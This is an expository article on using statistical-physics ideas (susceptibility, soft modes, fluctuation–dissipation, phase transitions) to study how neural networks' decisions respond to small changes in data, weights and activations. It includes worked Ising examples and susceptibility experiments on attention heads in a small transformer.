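# Linear response, susceptibility and phase transitions as tools for understanding neural network decisions

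## Susceptibility, soft modes and phase transitions in physics, and the parts of a neural network

Linear response theory is the part of statistical physics that describes how systems respond to small disturbances. For example, a physicist can apply a weak magnetic field to a piece of iron and measure how strongly the iron magnetizes. If the field is weak enough, the magnetization is proportional to it, and the ratio between the two depends on how the iron's atoms interact. Physicists can therefore learn about those interactions by measuring the ratio, without examining individual atoms.

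Since 2025 several research groups have applied the same mathematics to neural networks. Unlike the atoms in a magnet, the numbers inside a network can all be inspected, but there are millions or billions of them, and reading them one by one explains very little. The method could be used to find fragile decisions, meaning choices that a small push can change. Some of the physics applies exactly to networks, while some provides only vocabulary. Telling the two apart requires first knowing what the terms mean for a magnet.

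### The Ising model

The Ising model is the standard toy model of a magnet. It is a grid of spins, each of which is either up (+1) or down (−1). A configuration, w, is one complete assignment of ups and downs. Its energy is

H(w) = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring spins and J is a positive number, here 1, for the strength of the coupling. Neighbours that agree lower the energy, so the two configurations of lowest energy are all up and all down.

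Heat can keep the magnet from settling into one of those two configurations. At a given temperature, the probability of a configuration follows the Boltzmann distribution, p(w) = exp(−βH(w))/Z, where β is the inverse temperature (large β means cold) and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Flipping one spin in a fully aligned grid breaks four agreements and raises the energy by 8. At β = 0.1, the configuration with that spin flipped is still 0.45 times as likely as the fully aligned one, and because disordered configurations vastly outnumber ordered ones, the magnet is usually disordered. At β = 0.7, the factor is about 0.004, and the magnet is mostly aligned.

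An observable is any quantity whose response is measured. The natural one here is the magnetization M, the sum of all the spins. Its average size per spin is the order parameter, a number that distinguishes the system's phases. It is near 0 in the disordered phase and near 1 when the spins line up. The inverse temperature β is the control parameter, the setting an experimenter varies. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer from the research organisation Timaeus, simulated a 20 by 20 grid of spins and found a random mosaic at β = 0.10, large patches near 0.44 and almost complete alignment at 0.70.

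On an infinite grid, the change happens at the critical point, which is known exactly: β = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407. This is a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change in large-scale behaviour at a particular value of a control parameter, which sharpens as the system grows. On a grid of 400 spins, the order parameter rises steeply but smoothly, and only the trend across larger and larger grids distinguishes a true transition from a steep curve. People who study language models often drop the requirement that the change sharpen with system size. For instance, *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) openly adopts a looser definition that includes any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour.

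Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh distinguish continuous phase transitions, in which the order parameter goes to zero without a jump, from discontinuous (or first-order) ones, in which it jumps. The Ising magnet has a continuous transition at its critical point, but it can also have a discontinuous one. Suppose the magnet is cold, with most spins down, and the magnetic field slowly changes from favouring down to favouring up. The magnetization stays negative for a while after the field changes sign, then flips all at once. When the field is reversed, the magnetization flips back at a different field value. Physicists call this dependence on the path hysteresis.

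Now for the small push. Apply a weak uniform field h, which adds a term −hM to the energy, and the average magnetization shifts a little. The susceptibility is the change in that average per unit of field, in the limit of a small field:

χ = d⟨M⟩/dh at h = 0,

with the angle brackets standing for an average over the Boltzmann distribution. The definition works just as well for other pushes and other observables. One could apply the field to a single spin and record the magnetization of a distant corner.

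When the magnet is hot, each spin responds more or less alone and χ is small. Near β = 0.44 the spins fluctuate in large clusters, so a field far too weak to hold one spin in place can flip a whole cluster, and χ has a tall peak (on an infinite grid it diverges). In the cold magnet most spins are already aligned and a weak field changes little, so χ falls again if one measures it within one of the two aligned states. A theorem called the fluctuation–dissipation identity makes χ much easier to measure. It states that χ equals β times a covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together, taken with no field applied. A field therefore has a large effect on a magnet whose magnetization already fluctuates a lot without one.

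### Finding a wall from covariances

Elliott and Murfet used the identity to find a structure they had hidden in the 20 by 20 lattice. They removed all but one of the spins in a column down the middle, which left a wall with a single gap. They then chose one probe spin in the left half and drew 20,000 configurations at each of a range of temperatures with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard simulation method. From these they computed the covariance of the probe with the total magnetization of the left half and, separately, of the right half. By the identity, each covariance gives that half's response to a field applied only to the probe.

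| Inverse temperature β | Covariance with left half | Covariance with right half | Ratio, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 0.2 | small | small | uninformative |
| about 0.3 to 0.4 | grows fast | stays small | peaks above 25, near 0.35 |
| near 0.44 | large | large | falls towards 1 |

The middle row is the useful one because correlations there reach across the left half but do not yet get past the wall. At the critical point, they pass through the gap and extend over the whole grid, so the probe covaries with everything. A system close to its transition is therefore very easy to move, but for the same reason, a push in one place can be less informative about which parts belong together.

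Above the critical value, both covariances collapsed in the simulation. Elliott and Murfet attribute this to the simulation getting stuck in one of the two aligned states, whereas the true distribution includes both and has large covariances. They point out that measurements on neural networks have a similar limitation, since they also cover only the neighbourhood of one trained state.

Distance could explain part of the ratio of 25, because correlations fade with distance and a probe in the left half would covary more with the left half even on an unbroken grid. The primer's other example is better evidence. It uses a grid with closed outer edges and a gapless wall across the right half only, which gives three regions: an open region on the left, a top-right region and a bottom-right region. With two probes in each region and β = 0.44, each probe had a covariance of roughly 25 to 41 with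 its own region. Probes in the two right-hand regions had covariances of about 11 to 16 with the open left region, but only 0 to 1 with each other's region. Distance cannot explain this, because only a single row of missing spins separates the two right-hand regions. The two probes on the left also differed from each other. The upper one had a covariance of 15 with the top right and 3 with the bottom right, while the lower one had covariances of 4 and 13.

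Someone who had only this table of eighteen numbers could sketch the floor plan, but they would still need to know which spins to add up as a "region". Here the experimenters had drawn the regions themselves. Responses show how strongly given parts are coupled, but identifying the parts takes further work.

### Soft and stiff directions

Most systems resist pushes more in some directions than in others. An example is a ball at the lowest point of a long valley with steep walls and a floor that rises gently towards the ends. Suppose its energy is ½(100x² + y²), where x is its position across the valley, y is its position along it, and 100 and 1 are the stiffnesses in those directions. Under a steady force, the ball comes to rest at a displacement equal to the force divided by the stiffness, so the same force moves it a hundred times as far along the valley as across it. A diagonal push, with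 a force of 0.7 in each direction, moves it 0.7 along and 0.007 across, and nearly any other push also moves it mostly along the valley.

That is a soft direction, which physicists call a soft mode. A small push moves the system far along it because the energy rises only slightly. The direction across the valley is stiff. The same calculation works in more than two dimensions. The eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives of the energy are the independent directions, and the eigenvalues λ are their stiffnesses. Dividing the push along each direction by its λ gives the displacement in that direction.

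Soft modes calculated from a simple model can match variation measured in real systems. Russo, Husain and Murugan (2024), in *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems*, describe an analysis of 35 families of proteins in which four or five directions captured most of the variation in shape within a family. The analysts also modelled one protein from each family as atoms joined by springs. Its softest deformations ran largely along the same directions, even though mutations had produced the variation within the families and the spring model contains no mutations.

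Thermal motion reveals the same directions. If the ball jiggles at random, the variance of its position in each direction is 1/(βλ), so it wanders ten times as far along the valley as across it. This is the fluctuation–dissipation identity again, and it connects softness with the peak in the magnet's susceptibility. Near the critical point, the total magnetization has become soft, meaning that very little opposes a shift in it.

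For a soft mode to make an observable respond, the push has to act along the soft direction and the observable has to change along it. The ball's position across the valley, for example, barely changes while the ball rolls a long way along the valley floor. Similarly, a soft direction in a network may have nothing to do with a particular decision.

### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss. The loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

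The model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token position and processes these vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which are small networks that process each position separately. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, vary with the prompt, while the weights are fixed after training.

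The model uses its last vector to compute a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logit difference between two candidate answers, also called the margin, is a convenient measure of a decision. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) give models of the GPT-2 type a list of capitals that ends with "The capital of Spain is" and subtract the logit of "London" from that of "Madrid". The choice between the two flips when the difference changes sign. The favoured answer is about 148 times as likely as the other at a margin of 5, but only 1.1 times as likely at a margin of 0.1, where a very small change is enough to reverse the choice.

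Researchers find out what a component does mostly by interfering with it. Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output to see how the prediction changes. In a typical case, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of questions that models get wrong after a harmless rewording, describes setting the output of one attention or MLP block to zero and checking whether the right answer comes back. Activation patching is gentler and swaps in the activations from a different prompt. Neither change is necessarily small, so linear response may not predict the result.

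Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector is usually the average activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the average on prompts that show its opposite, multiplied by a number called the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) starts from the observation that the behaviour does not appear when the strength is too low, and the model's output degrades when it is too high.

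A fragile decision direction is a direction in activation space along which a small push changes the model's choice. What counts as "small" is less obvious than for a magnet. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports pushes of up to about 13% of the typical length of the residual vector, and calls them moderate because one earlier steering study used a vector nearly ten times as long as the residual stream. Yet in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that did not lower accuracy on multiplication problems by more than five points was 1%.

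### Four things to push

A magnet's susceptibility is the response of its average magnetization to a field. In a neural network, one can perturb at least four different things, and "susceptibility" means something different for each.

The training data is one thing that can be perturbed. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers shifting the Pile, a large public collection of text, slightly towards computer code or legal documents. The weights take the place of the spins, and the loss takes the place of the energy. The response is the change in an observable tied to one component, such as an attention head, averaged over many weight settings close to the trained ones. Like the magnet's susceptibility, this data susceptibility involves a probability distribution and an inverse temperature. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026),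 Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues trained a transformer on random grids of filled and empty sites and varied a physical parameter, the probability of filling a site. But an average over nearby weights does not predict what more training would do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws this distinction and instead studies the response by continuing training and observing the result.

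One can also perturb the activations while keeping the weights and the prompt fixed. The response is then the change in the logit difference, and its rate is an ordinary gradient, the activation sensitivity. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez write the resulting slope as χ, the physicists' symbol for susceptibility, but there is no temperature and there are no fluctuations to average over. The response therefore can't be calculated from a covariance unless one adds a source of randomness.

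For a control setting such as steering strength, the response over a whole range of values is of more interest than the slope at zero. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* compares steering strength to a constant applied field and follows the model's behaviour as the strength varies. The equivalent experiment on a magnet is to sweep the field or the temperature and look for a sudden change.

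Finally, a language model usually samples its next token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's logit and T is a setting called temperature. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, and at very high T it picks almost uniformly. Each pick becomes input for all later ones, so a chance difference early on can change everything that follows. Arnold and colleagues vary T and measure how quickly the distribution over whole passages changes. For a single token, the formula is a Boltzmann distribution with energy −z. The distribution over passages generally isn't, because the model rescales its probabilities to add up to one at every token, whereas a magnet's distribution has a single normalizing constant Z for the whole configuration.

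## Theory: how the physics of small responses applies to weights and to activations

The proof of the magnet's fluctuation–dissipation identity assumes only a Boltzmann distribution and a push that adds a small term to the energy, so the identity holds for any system that has both. Researchers can construct both for a network's weights. The activations have neither, because a network computes them in a fixed order and gets the same result every time for the same input.

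### From a change in the data to a covariance

Take a trained network with weights w₀. Its loss L(w) is the average, over the training data, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Baker and colleagues use the loss to define a probability distribution over weight settings near the trained one:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

This is the local posterior, where n is the number of training examples, β is an inverse temperature, and γ sets how tightly the second term holds the weights near w₀. The name comes from Bayesian statistics. Since the loss is a negative log-probability, exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that a model with weights w gives to the whole training set, so at β = 1 the formula is Bayes' theorem with a Gaussian prior centred on w₀. The product nβ corresponds to the magnet's inverse temperature.

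The push replaces a small fraction h of the training data with data from another source, such as legal documents. Because the loss is an average over data, it changes from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old one. A magnetic field of strength h changes a magnet's energy in the same way, by adding −hM, where M is the magnetization.

Now take any observable φ, and write π(w) for the factor that holds the weights near w₀. Its average under the changed data is

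⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw / ∫ e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)) π dw.

Differentiate this with respect to h and set h to zero. In the numerator, the exponential brings down a factor of −nβΔL, which contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩. The denominator also depends on h and contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. The sum of the two is −nβ times a covariance:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL).

Baker and colleagues divide by nβ and call the result the susceptibility, so χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). The minus sign is there because adding the new data makes weight settings with a high loss on that data less probable, so an observable that is large in those settings falls.

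The right-hand side contains only averages over the original distribution, so one can estimate the response without retraining. One can draw a single set of weight samples with SGLD, a noisy form of gradient descent, and use it to estimate the response to any change in the data. Because ΔL is an average over examples, the susceptibility to a new source is the average of the susceptibilities to its individual examples. Elliott and Murfet point out that statisticians had already derived the same identity for the effect of giving one data point more weight.

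The linear formula is reliable when nβh times the typical variation of ΔL across the posterior is well below one, because the next term in the expansion contains (nβh)². A small h does not guarantee this when nβ is large. Suppose nβ is 1,000 and ΔL varies by about 0.01 between sampled weight settings. Replacing 1% of the data (h = 0.01) makes the product 0.1, which is small enough. Replacing 20% makes it 2, and the linear formula may then be badly wrong.

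### How well a trained network meets the assumptions

The derivation assumes a distribution over weights, a small push and equilibrium, meaning that the system visits each weight setting with the frequency the Boltzmann formula gives. Training a network once produces only a single weight setting. The identity is still exact for the local posterior, because researchers define that distribution around the trained weights. But having only one setting becomes a problem when they use the result to predict what training on different data would produce.

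Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes training random because each step estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering even late in training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that this jitter leads to a Boltzmann distribution in special cases, such as when the noise is about equally strong in every direction. The effective temperature is then proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites a stricter result by Chaudhari and Soatto, that the energy in SGD's long-run distribution equals the training loss if and only if the noise is the same in all directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as a sampler of this kind,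 but assumes small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset and noise that changes slowly as the weights move. If every step uses the full dataset, the temperature is zero and there are no fluctuations to measure.

In practice the noise differs a lot between directions, and this can reverse the usual relation between flatness and fluctuation. A ball jiggling in a valley moves furthest along the flat floor, but Feng and Tu found that the weights of networks trained with SGD fluctuated more in directions where the loss was steeper. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that the Boltzmann formula still holds near a fixed point for some energy function, but that function generally isn't the loss. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*,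 derived the reversed relation for a two-layer linear network, where it comes from the coupling between the layers. They also discuss why SGD is out of equilibrium, meaning that the weights can keep circulating in one direction, whereas in equilibrium each transition happens as often as its reverse.

Their analysis also includes a case where the fluctuations disappear. A linear network with more weights than training examples can fit every example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero, so the weights stop moving whichever examples are in the batch. A covariance computed from these fluctuations would be zero for every observable, but the weights would move again if training continued with added examples that the network got wrong.

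Some evidence suggests that SGD and the posterior are nevertheless close. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material in which some regions are hard to reach. They trained many identical networks on a toy dataset of two interleaved crescents, sorted the solutions into clusters, and compared how often SGD and a posterior sampler landed in each. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After a correction for how easily SGD can reach each region, the distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would mean identical). But they chose the correction's length scale to fit the SGD runs, which accounts for part of the agreement. The theory also assumes that training reaches an approximate steady state, and it does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most language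 models use.

*Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) derives weaker relations for SGD that assume only that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. These relations connect measurable quantities with settings of the algorithm. They are useful for studying training, but they don't give a formula for the response to new data.

The covariance formula is exact in the neighbourhood of the trained network, but it only approximates what happens when the network is retrained. We need experiments to measure how good that approximation is.

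### Curvature and the readout

To see which pushes have large effects, suppose the loss near w₀ is a bowl, L ≈ ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀). H is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, rather than the magnet's energy. If one ignores the γ term for the moment, the local posterior is a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ). Let g be the force that the new data exerts on the weights, which is minus the gradient of ΔL. Let c be the readout, meaning the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the weights. The identity then becomes

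d(logit difference)/dh = cᵀH⁻¹g.

Suppose two weights have the same curvatures as the two directions of the valley, 100 and 1. A unit push on each moves the first weight by 0.01 and the second by 1. The effect on the decision depends on the readout c. If c = (1, 0), the logit difference depends only on the stiff weight and moves by 0.01. If c = (0, 1), it depends only on the soft weight and moves by 1. If the decision has a margin of 0.5 and the push acts against the favoured answer, only the second change flips it. The push and the loss are the same in both cases, so curvature alone doesn't determine which decisions are fragile.

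Statisticians call −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ΔL an influence function, and have long used it to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for more or less. Elliott and Murfet show that when the Hessian is invertible, it equals the susceptibility to leading order, apart from a factor of nβ. The usual derivation assumes that training finds a single best weight setting, which is false for neural networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, avoid this assumption by treating each training run as one draw from a distribution over final weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, an influence function approximates how changing the data shifts that distribution. One proof tracks each step of SGD with a shrinking learning rate, and another starts from a Boltzmann distribution at low temperature. The first proof requires that the removed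 data point exert no force along perfectly flat directions, since nothing would limit movement along them.

In a regression task on the strength of concrete, the correlation between predictions from influence functions and those from a method that needs more computation, because it differentiates through the whole training run, reached about 90% late in training. But estimates for a single network are noisy. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common ways of estimating influence give inconsistent results when only the order of the training data changes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes work by Bae and colleagues in which practical influence functions tracked something other than the effect of retraining without an example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think noise explains much of this apparent failure, because removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution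 of outcomes so little that detecting the shift takes many retrained networks.

In large networks, many eigenvalues of the Hessian are at or near zero, so H⁻¹ is enormous or doesn't exist. The covariance still exists, and Elliott and Murfet give this as a main reason for preferring it. In the bowl approximation, the γ term changes the variance along a direction of curvature λ from 1/(nβλ) to 1/(nβλ + γ). A flat direction therefore has variance 1/γ, which is set by the experimenter's choice of γ. Measured responses along the flattest directions partly reflect this choice, so a study should check whether its results change with γ.

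The formula cᵀH⁻¹g also fails for one important kind of observable. Baker and colleagues measure the loss as a function of one component's weights, with all other weights fixed. At a minimum this loss has no slope, so c is zero and the leading term vanishes. Elliott and Murfet calculate the next term for the loss of the whole network, which depends on the curvature of the loss on the added example and on how the curvature of L varies with the weights. A large susceptibility of this kind reflects the shape of the loss around the trained weights, but it does not mean that some choice is about to flip.

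### The forward pass

Fix the weights and the prompt, and let x be the residual stream at some layer, with the vectors for all token positions joined into one long list. The layer adds a vector f(x), so the next value is x + f(x). If an experimenter adds a small vector δ to x, the difference after that layer is (I + J)δ, where I is the identity matrix and the Jacobian J contains the derivatives of f. Each later layer multiplies the difference by its own matrix. With r for the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the final residual stream, the total change is

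Δm ≈ rᵀ(I + J_K) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)δ = sᵀδ,

where K is the number of layers after the push. The vector s is the activation sensitivity, and backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, finds it in one pass.

This formula has no curvature term because nothing pulls the activations back to where they were. The response per unit of push is largest along s. The shortest push that brings a margin m to zero points against s and has length m/‖s‖. With a margin of 0.5 and a sensitivity of length 2, that length is 0.25. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has only about 3% of its length along s, so a random push would have to be about 8 units long, by which point the linear approximation may have failed.

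These responses don't come from an equilibrium system, because a Boltzmann distribution would make them symmetric whatever the energy function. In a magnet, for example, a field on spin A changes the average of spin B exactly as much as the same field on spin B changes the average of spin A, because covariance is symmetric. In a forward pass, a push at layer 3 can change the activations at layer 10, but not the reverse.

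An experimenter can still obtain a fluctuation identity by adding noise. Suppose ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and m(x + ε) is the logit difference after adding it to the activations. A result called Stein's lemma states that

Cov(ε, m(x + ε)) = σ² × (the average gradient of m over the noise).

It follows from writing the covariance as an integral against the Gaussian density and integrating by parts, since the derivative of that density is −ε/σ² times the density. The result looks like the magnet's identity with 1/σ² as the inverse temperature.

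But here the experimenter adds the noise, and the result depends on how much. Take a logit difference that varies with a single activation as m = 2x + x³. At x = 0 the gradient is 2. With σ = 0.1, the covariance divided by σ² is 2.03, but with σ = 1 it is 5, because more of the samples fall where the curve is steeper. This averaged slope may help predict the effect of moderate pushes, and measuring it doesn't require access to gradients. However, the experimenter makes the noise equally strong in all directions, so its spread doesn't show which directions are soft.

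### Soft weight directions and fragile activation directions

Fisher information measures how quickly a model's predictions change as its weights change. If the weights move by a small δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) notes that a small change of the same size can have a much larger effect in some directions than in others. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes Fisher information as a relative of the Hessian that does not need a loss function. Studies of the Hessian in trained networks typically find a few stiff directions and a great many with almost no curvature.

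For a loss built from log-probabilities, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities match those of the data. In that case, predictions on the training data stay the same along any direction in which the loss is flat. For example, some networks have units that output zero for negative inputs and copy positive ones. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, so this direction in weight space is perfectly soft and moving along it never changes a decision.

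A fragile activation direction is nearly the opposite of a soft mode in weight space. For a choice between two answers, the Fisher information with respect to the activations is p(1 − p)ssᵀ, where p is the probability of the favoured answer and s is the activation sensitivity. The only direction with a nonzero eigenvalue is s. A fragile direction is therefore the stiffest one by this measure, because a small step along it changes the prediction most. People who call it a "soft mode" mean that moving along it easily changes the answer, whereas in weight space a soft mode is a direction in which the weights can move easily without changing the loss.

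A soft weight direction can still matter for a few inputs, even though moving along it barely changes the average loss. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* describes work by Merullo and colleagues on language models, where high-curvature directions encoded structure resembling reasoning and lower-curvature directions encoded memorised examples. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) argues that the training data barely constrain the flat directions, but that moving along them can change predictions for inputs from a different distribution.

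### Disagreement between retrained copies

If the training data barely constrain a direction in weight space, retrained copies of a network should end up at different places along it. Decisions that depend on such directions should then vary most from copy to copy.

In the bowl approximation, the variance of the logit difference is cᵀH⁻¹c/(nβ). For the two weights above, with nβ = 100, the standard deviation is 0.01 if the readout depends on the stiff weight and 0.1 if it depends on the soft one. If the average margin is 0.05, about 31% of copies would make the opposite choice with the soft readout, and almost none would with the stiff one.

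Part of the prediction holds even without equilibrium. In a linear network with more weights than examples, gradient descent changes the weights only along combinations of the training inputs. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. Copies with different random starts therefore differ in exactly the directions that the data don't constrain, but the size of the differences depends on the starting values, so the variance formula above would give the wrong size.

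Research on underspecification has established part of the prediction, that copies of a model disagree. A model is underspecified when its training data and design leave several different solutions open. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier studies, including one by D'Amour and colleagues, in which models that differed only in their random seed reached nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions. These studies don't show that the disagreements occur on the inputs whose predictions depend on soft directions.

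Madras, Atwood and D'Amour tested that more directly in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (2019). For each input, they computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, removed the part along the stiffest directions of the Hessian, and used the length of the remainder as a score. They then trained 20 networks on the same data with different random seeds and compared the average score for each test input with the spread of the 20 predictions. The correlations were 0.87 on a wine-quality dataset, 0.76 on both the Boston and Abalone datasets, and 0.50 on Diabetes, where the ensembles' predictions varied far more.

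They also trained 20 networks on points from a noisy sine wave, with no points from a gap in the middle or from beyond either end. The networks disagreed most beyond the ends. In one network, after only two stiff directions were removed, the score separated inputs inside the training range from those outside it with an area under the curve above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance.

These results support the prediction. The correlations of 0.87 and 0.50 account for about three quarters and one quarter of the variance, respectively. However, the results come from small networks and measure the spread of a prediction rather than how often a choice flips. Inputs with a large gradient overall will also tend to have a large gradient along flat directions, so the correlations alone don't show how much removing stiff directions helped. It would be worth repeating the comparison on a language model's close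 decisions, with the total length of the gradient as a baseline.

A result from Mlodozeniec and colleagues limits the prediction. In their concrete-strength task, the gradient of the measured output had only a tiny component along directions where the Hessian was zero. Those directions were irrelevant to that output, like rescaling a unit's weights. Disagreement is more likely to come from directions that have little curvature but still affect the output for some unusual inputs.

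The same researchers found that the training data can affect how much retrained copies of a network disagree separately from their average prediction. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one training point changed the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other. Removing a different point changed that average only modestly but made the retrained networks disagree much more. Measuring only average responses would have missed this second point, which is more relevant to fragility.

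### Trained resistor networks

Some trainable systems do have an energy-like landscape for their internal state. Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2025) simulated electrical networks of 300 nodes joined by adjustable resistors in *Microscopic Imprints of Learned Solutions in Tunable Networks*. When someone applies a voltage or current, the node voltages settle at the values that minimise the dissipated power. Training adjusts the conductances (how easily each resistor carries current) until the outputs are right. In one task, two output voltages had to equal fixed combinations of two input voltages, such as 0.15 times the first plus 0.3 times the second.

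The conductances correspond to a neural network's weights and the voltages to its activations. The training error defines a landscape over the conductances, and the dissipated power defines one over the voltages. The voltage response to a current I is H⁻¹I, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the power. A voltage pattern that dissipates little power is a physical soft mode.

Guzman and colleagues defined a "tuning susceptibility" for each resistor to find which ones mattered most for the task. It lists the voltage drops across the resistor when a unit of current enters at each node in turn. If these drops are large, adjusting that resistor changes many of the network's responses. The sum of the squared drops can be written as a sum over the modes of the power landscape. Each mode contributes in proportion to one over its stiffness squared, so soft modes dominate. Across four kinds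 of task, with 50 starting conditions each, the softest 2 to 10 of the 301 modes accounted for nearly all of the total. The researchers warn against confusing this quantity with the ordinary linear response, since it describes how adjusting the network itself changes its responses.

The resistors with the largest tuning susceptibilities tended to be the ones whose adjustment raised the training error most, so soft directions for the voltages accompanied stiff directions for the conductances. An earlier analysis found that, for a task with a single input–output relation, the stiffness of the training error scales as the inverse fourth power of the softest mode's stiffness. Halving the mode's stiffness therefore multiplies the error's stiffness by 16. This rule fails for more complex tasks, but the tuning susceptibility still links the two stiffnesses.

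The measurement also showed how the networks worked. The highly susceptible resistors conducted poorly compared with their neighbours and acted as walls, separating the voltages on their two sides or channelling current towards particular outputs. One can find them without knowing the network's task, much as covariances revealed the walls in the Ising grid. Guzman and colleagues say that this kind of insight is unavailable for artificial neural networks, which have no physical landscape. A transformer's activations do not settle into a state of least power, so finding its fragile directions requires computing gradients or perturbing the activations.

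## Experiments that change the training data and measure the response of components

Baker and colleagues used the fluctuation–dissipation identity for weights to work out what individual attention heads do. They studied a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs, trained on text from the Pile. Earlier research had established what many of the heads do, so the researchers could compare their results with those findings.

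### From one attention head to a response matrix

The first step is to choose a component, which can be any subset of the weights. Here it is one attention head. Its observable φ is the increase in the model's average loss when the head's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed.

The next step is to sample weight settings near the trained ones with SGLD. For a head with weights v and trained values v₀, Elliott and Murfet write each step as

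v ← v − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(v) + γ(v − v₀)] + noise.

The terms in brackets come from the local posterior, with the loss measured on a random batch of text. The noise is Gaussian with variance ε. Baker and colleagues used ε = 0.001, nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With that γ, a weight that has no effect on the loss typically moves about 0.06 from its trained value.

At each sampled setting they also recorded ℓ, the loss on one particular token y in its context x. The per-token susceptibility of the head is

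χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where L is the average loss. This is the data susceptibility for a push that adds slightly more of that token in that context. Suppose three sampled settings raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on "Potter" after "Harry" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is then 0.0006, and χ is −0.0006.

In this example, disturbances of the head that hurt the model overall also make "Potter" less likely. The undisturbed head therefore seems to help predict "Potter", and Baker and colleagues say it expresses the continuation. If χ is positive, disturbances that hurt the model overall make the token more likely, and Baker and colleagues say the head suppresses it. A head could do this by predicting another token or by lowering the probability of this one. They apply this reading only after subtracting each head's average over all tokens, which removes a term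 that doesn't depend on the token.

They repeated the calculation for every head and for 20,000 tokens from each of their data sources, which included computer code, patents, legal opinions and emails. The results form a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head, like the table of covariances for the Ising grid with walls. They then rescaled the columns to the same variance and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer separately. PCA finds the weighted combination of heads that varies most from token to token, then the combination that varies most in what remains, and so on. Each principal component has a weight for every head and a score for every token.

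### The induction circuit in a small model

The most important known structure in this model is its induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If a text has already mentioned "phospholipase", the circuit helps the model complete the word when its first few letters appear again. The circuit needs two layers. A head in the lower layer records which token came just before each position. A head in the upper layer then finds an earlier position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. Baker and colleagues counted a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in ordinary text. This excludes pairs that the model could have memorised as common phrases.

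| Principal component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95.34% | 99.14% | nearly equal weight on all | word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Induction | 1.83% | 0.39% | induction circuit against the other heads | word endings against induction patterns |
| Brackets | 0.73% | 0.11% | several heads known to match brackets, and others | mainly closing brackets |

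The induction component had positive weights on exactly the five heads that earlier research had assigned to the circuit, three in layer 0 and two in layer 1, and negative weights on the other eleven. Baker and colleagues trained three more models from different random seeds. The circuit's heads vary from seed to seed, but the same component identified them in all four models.

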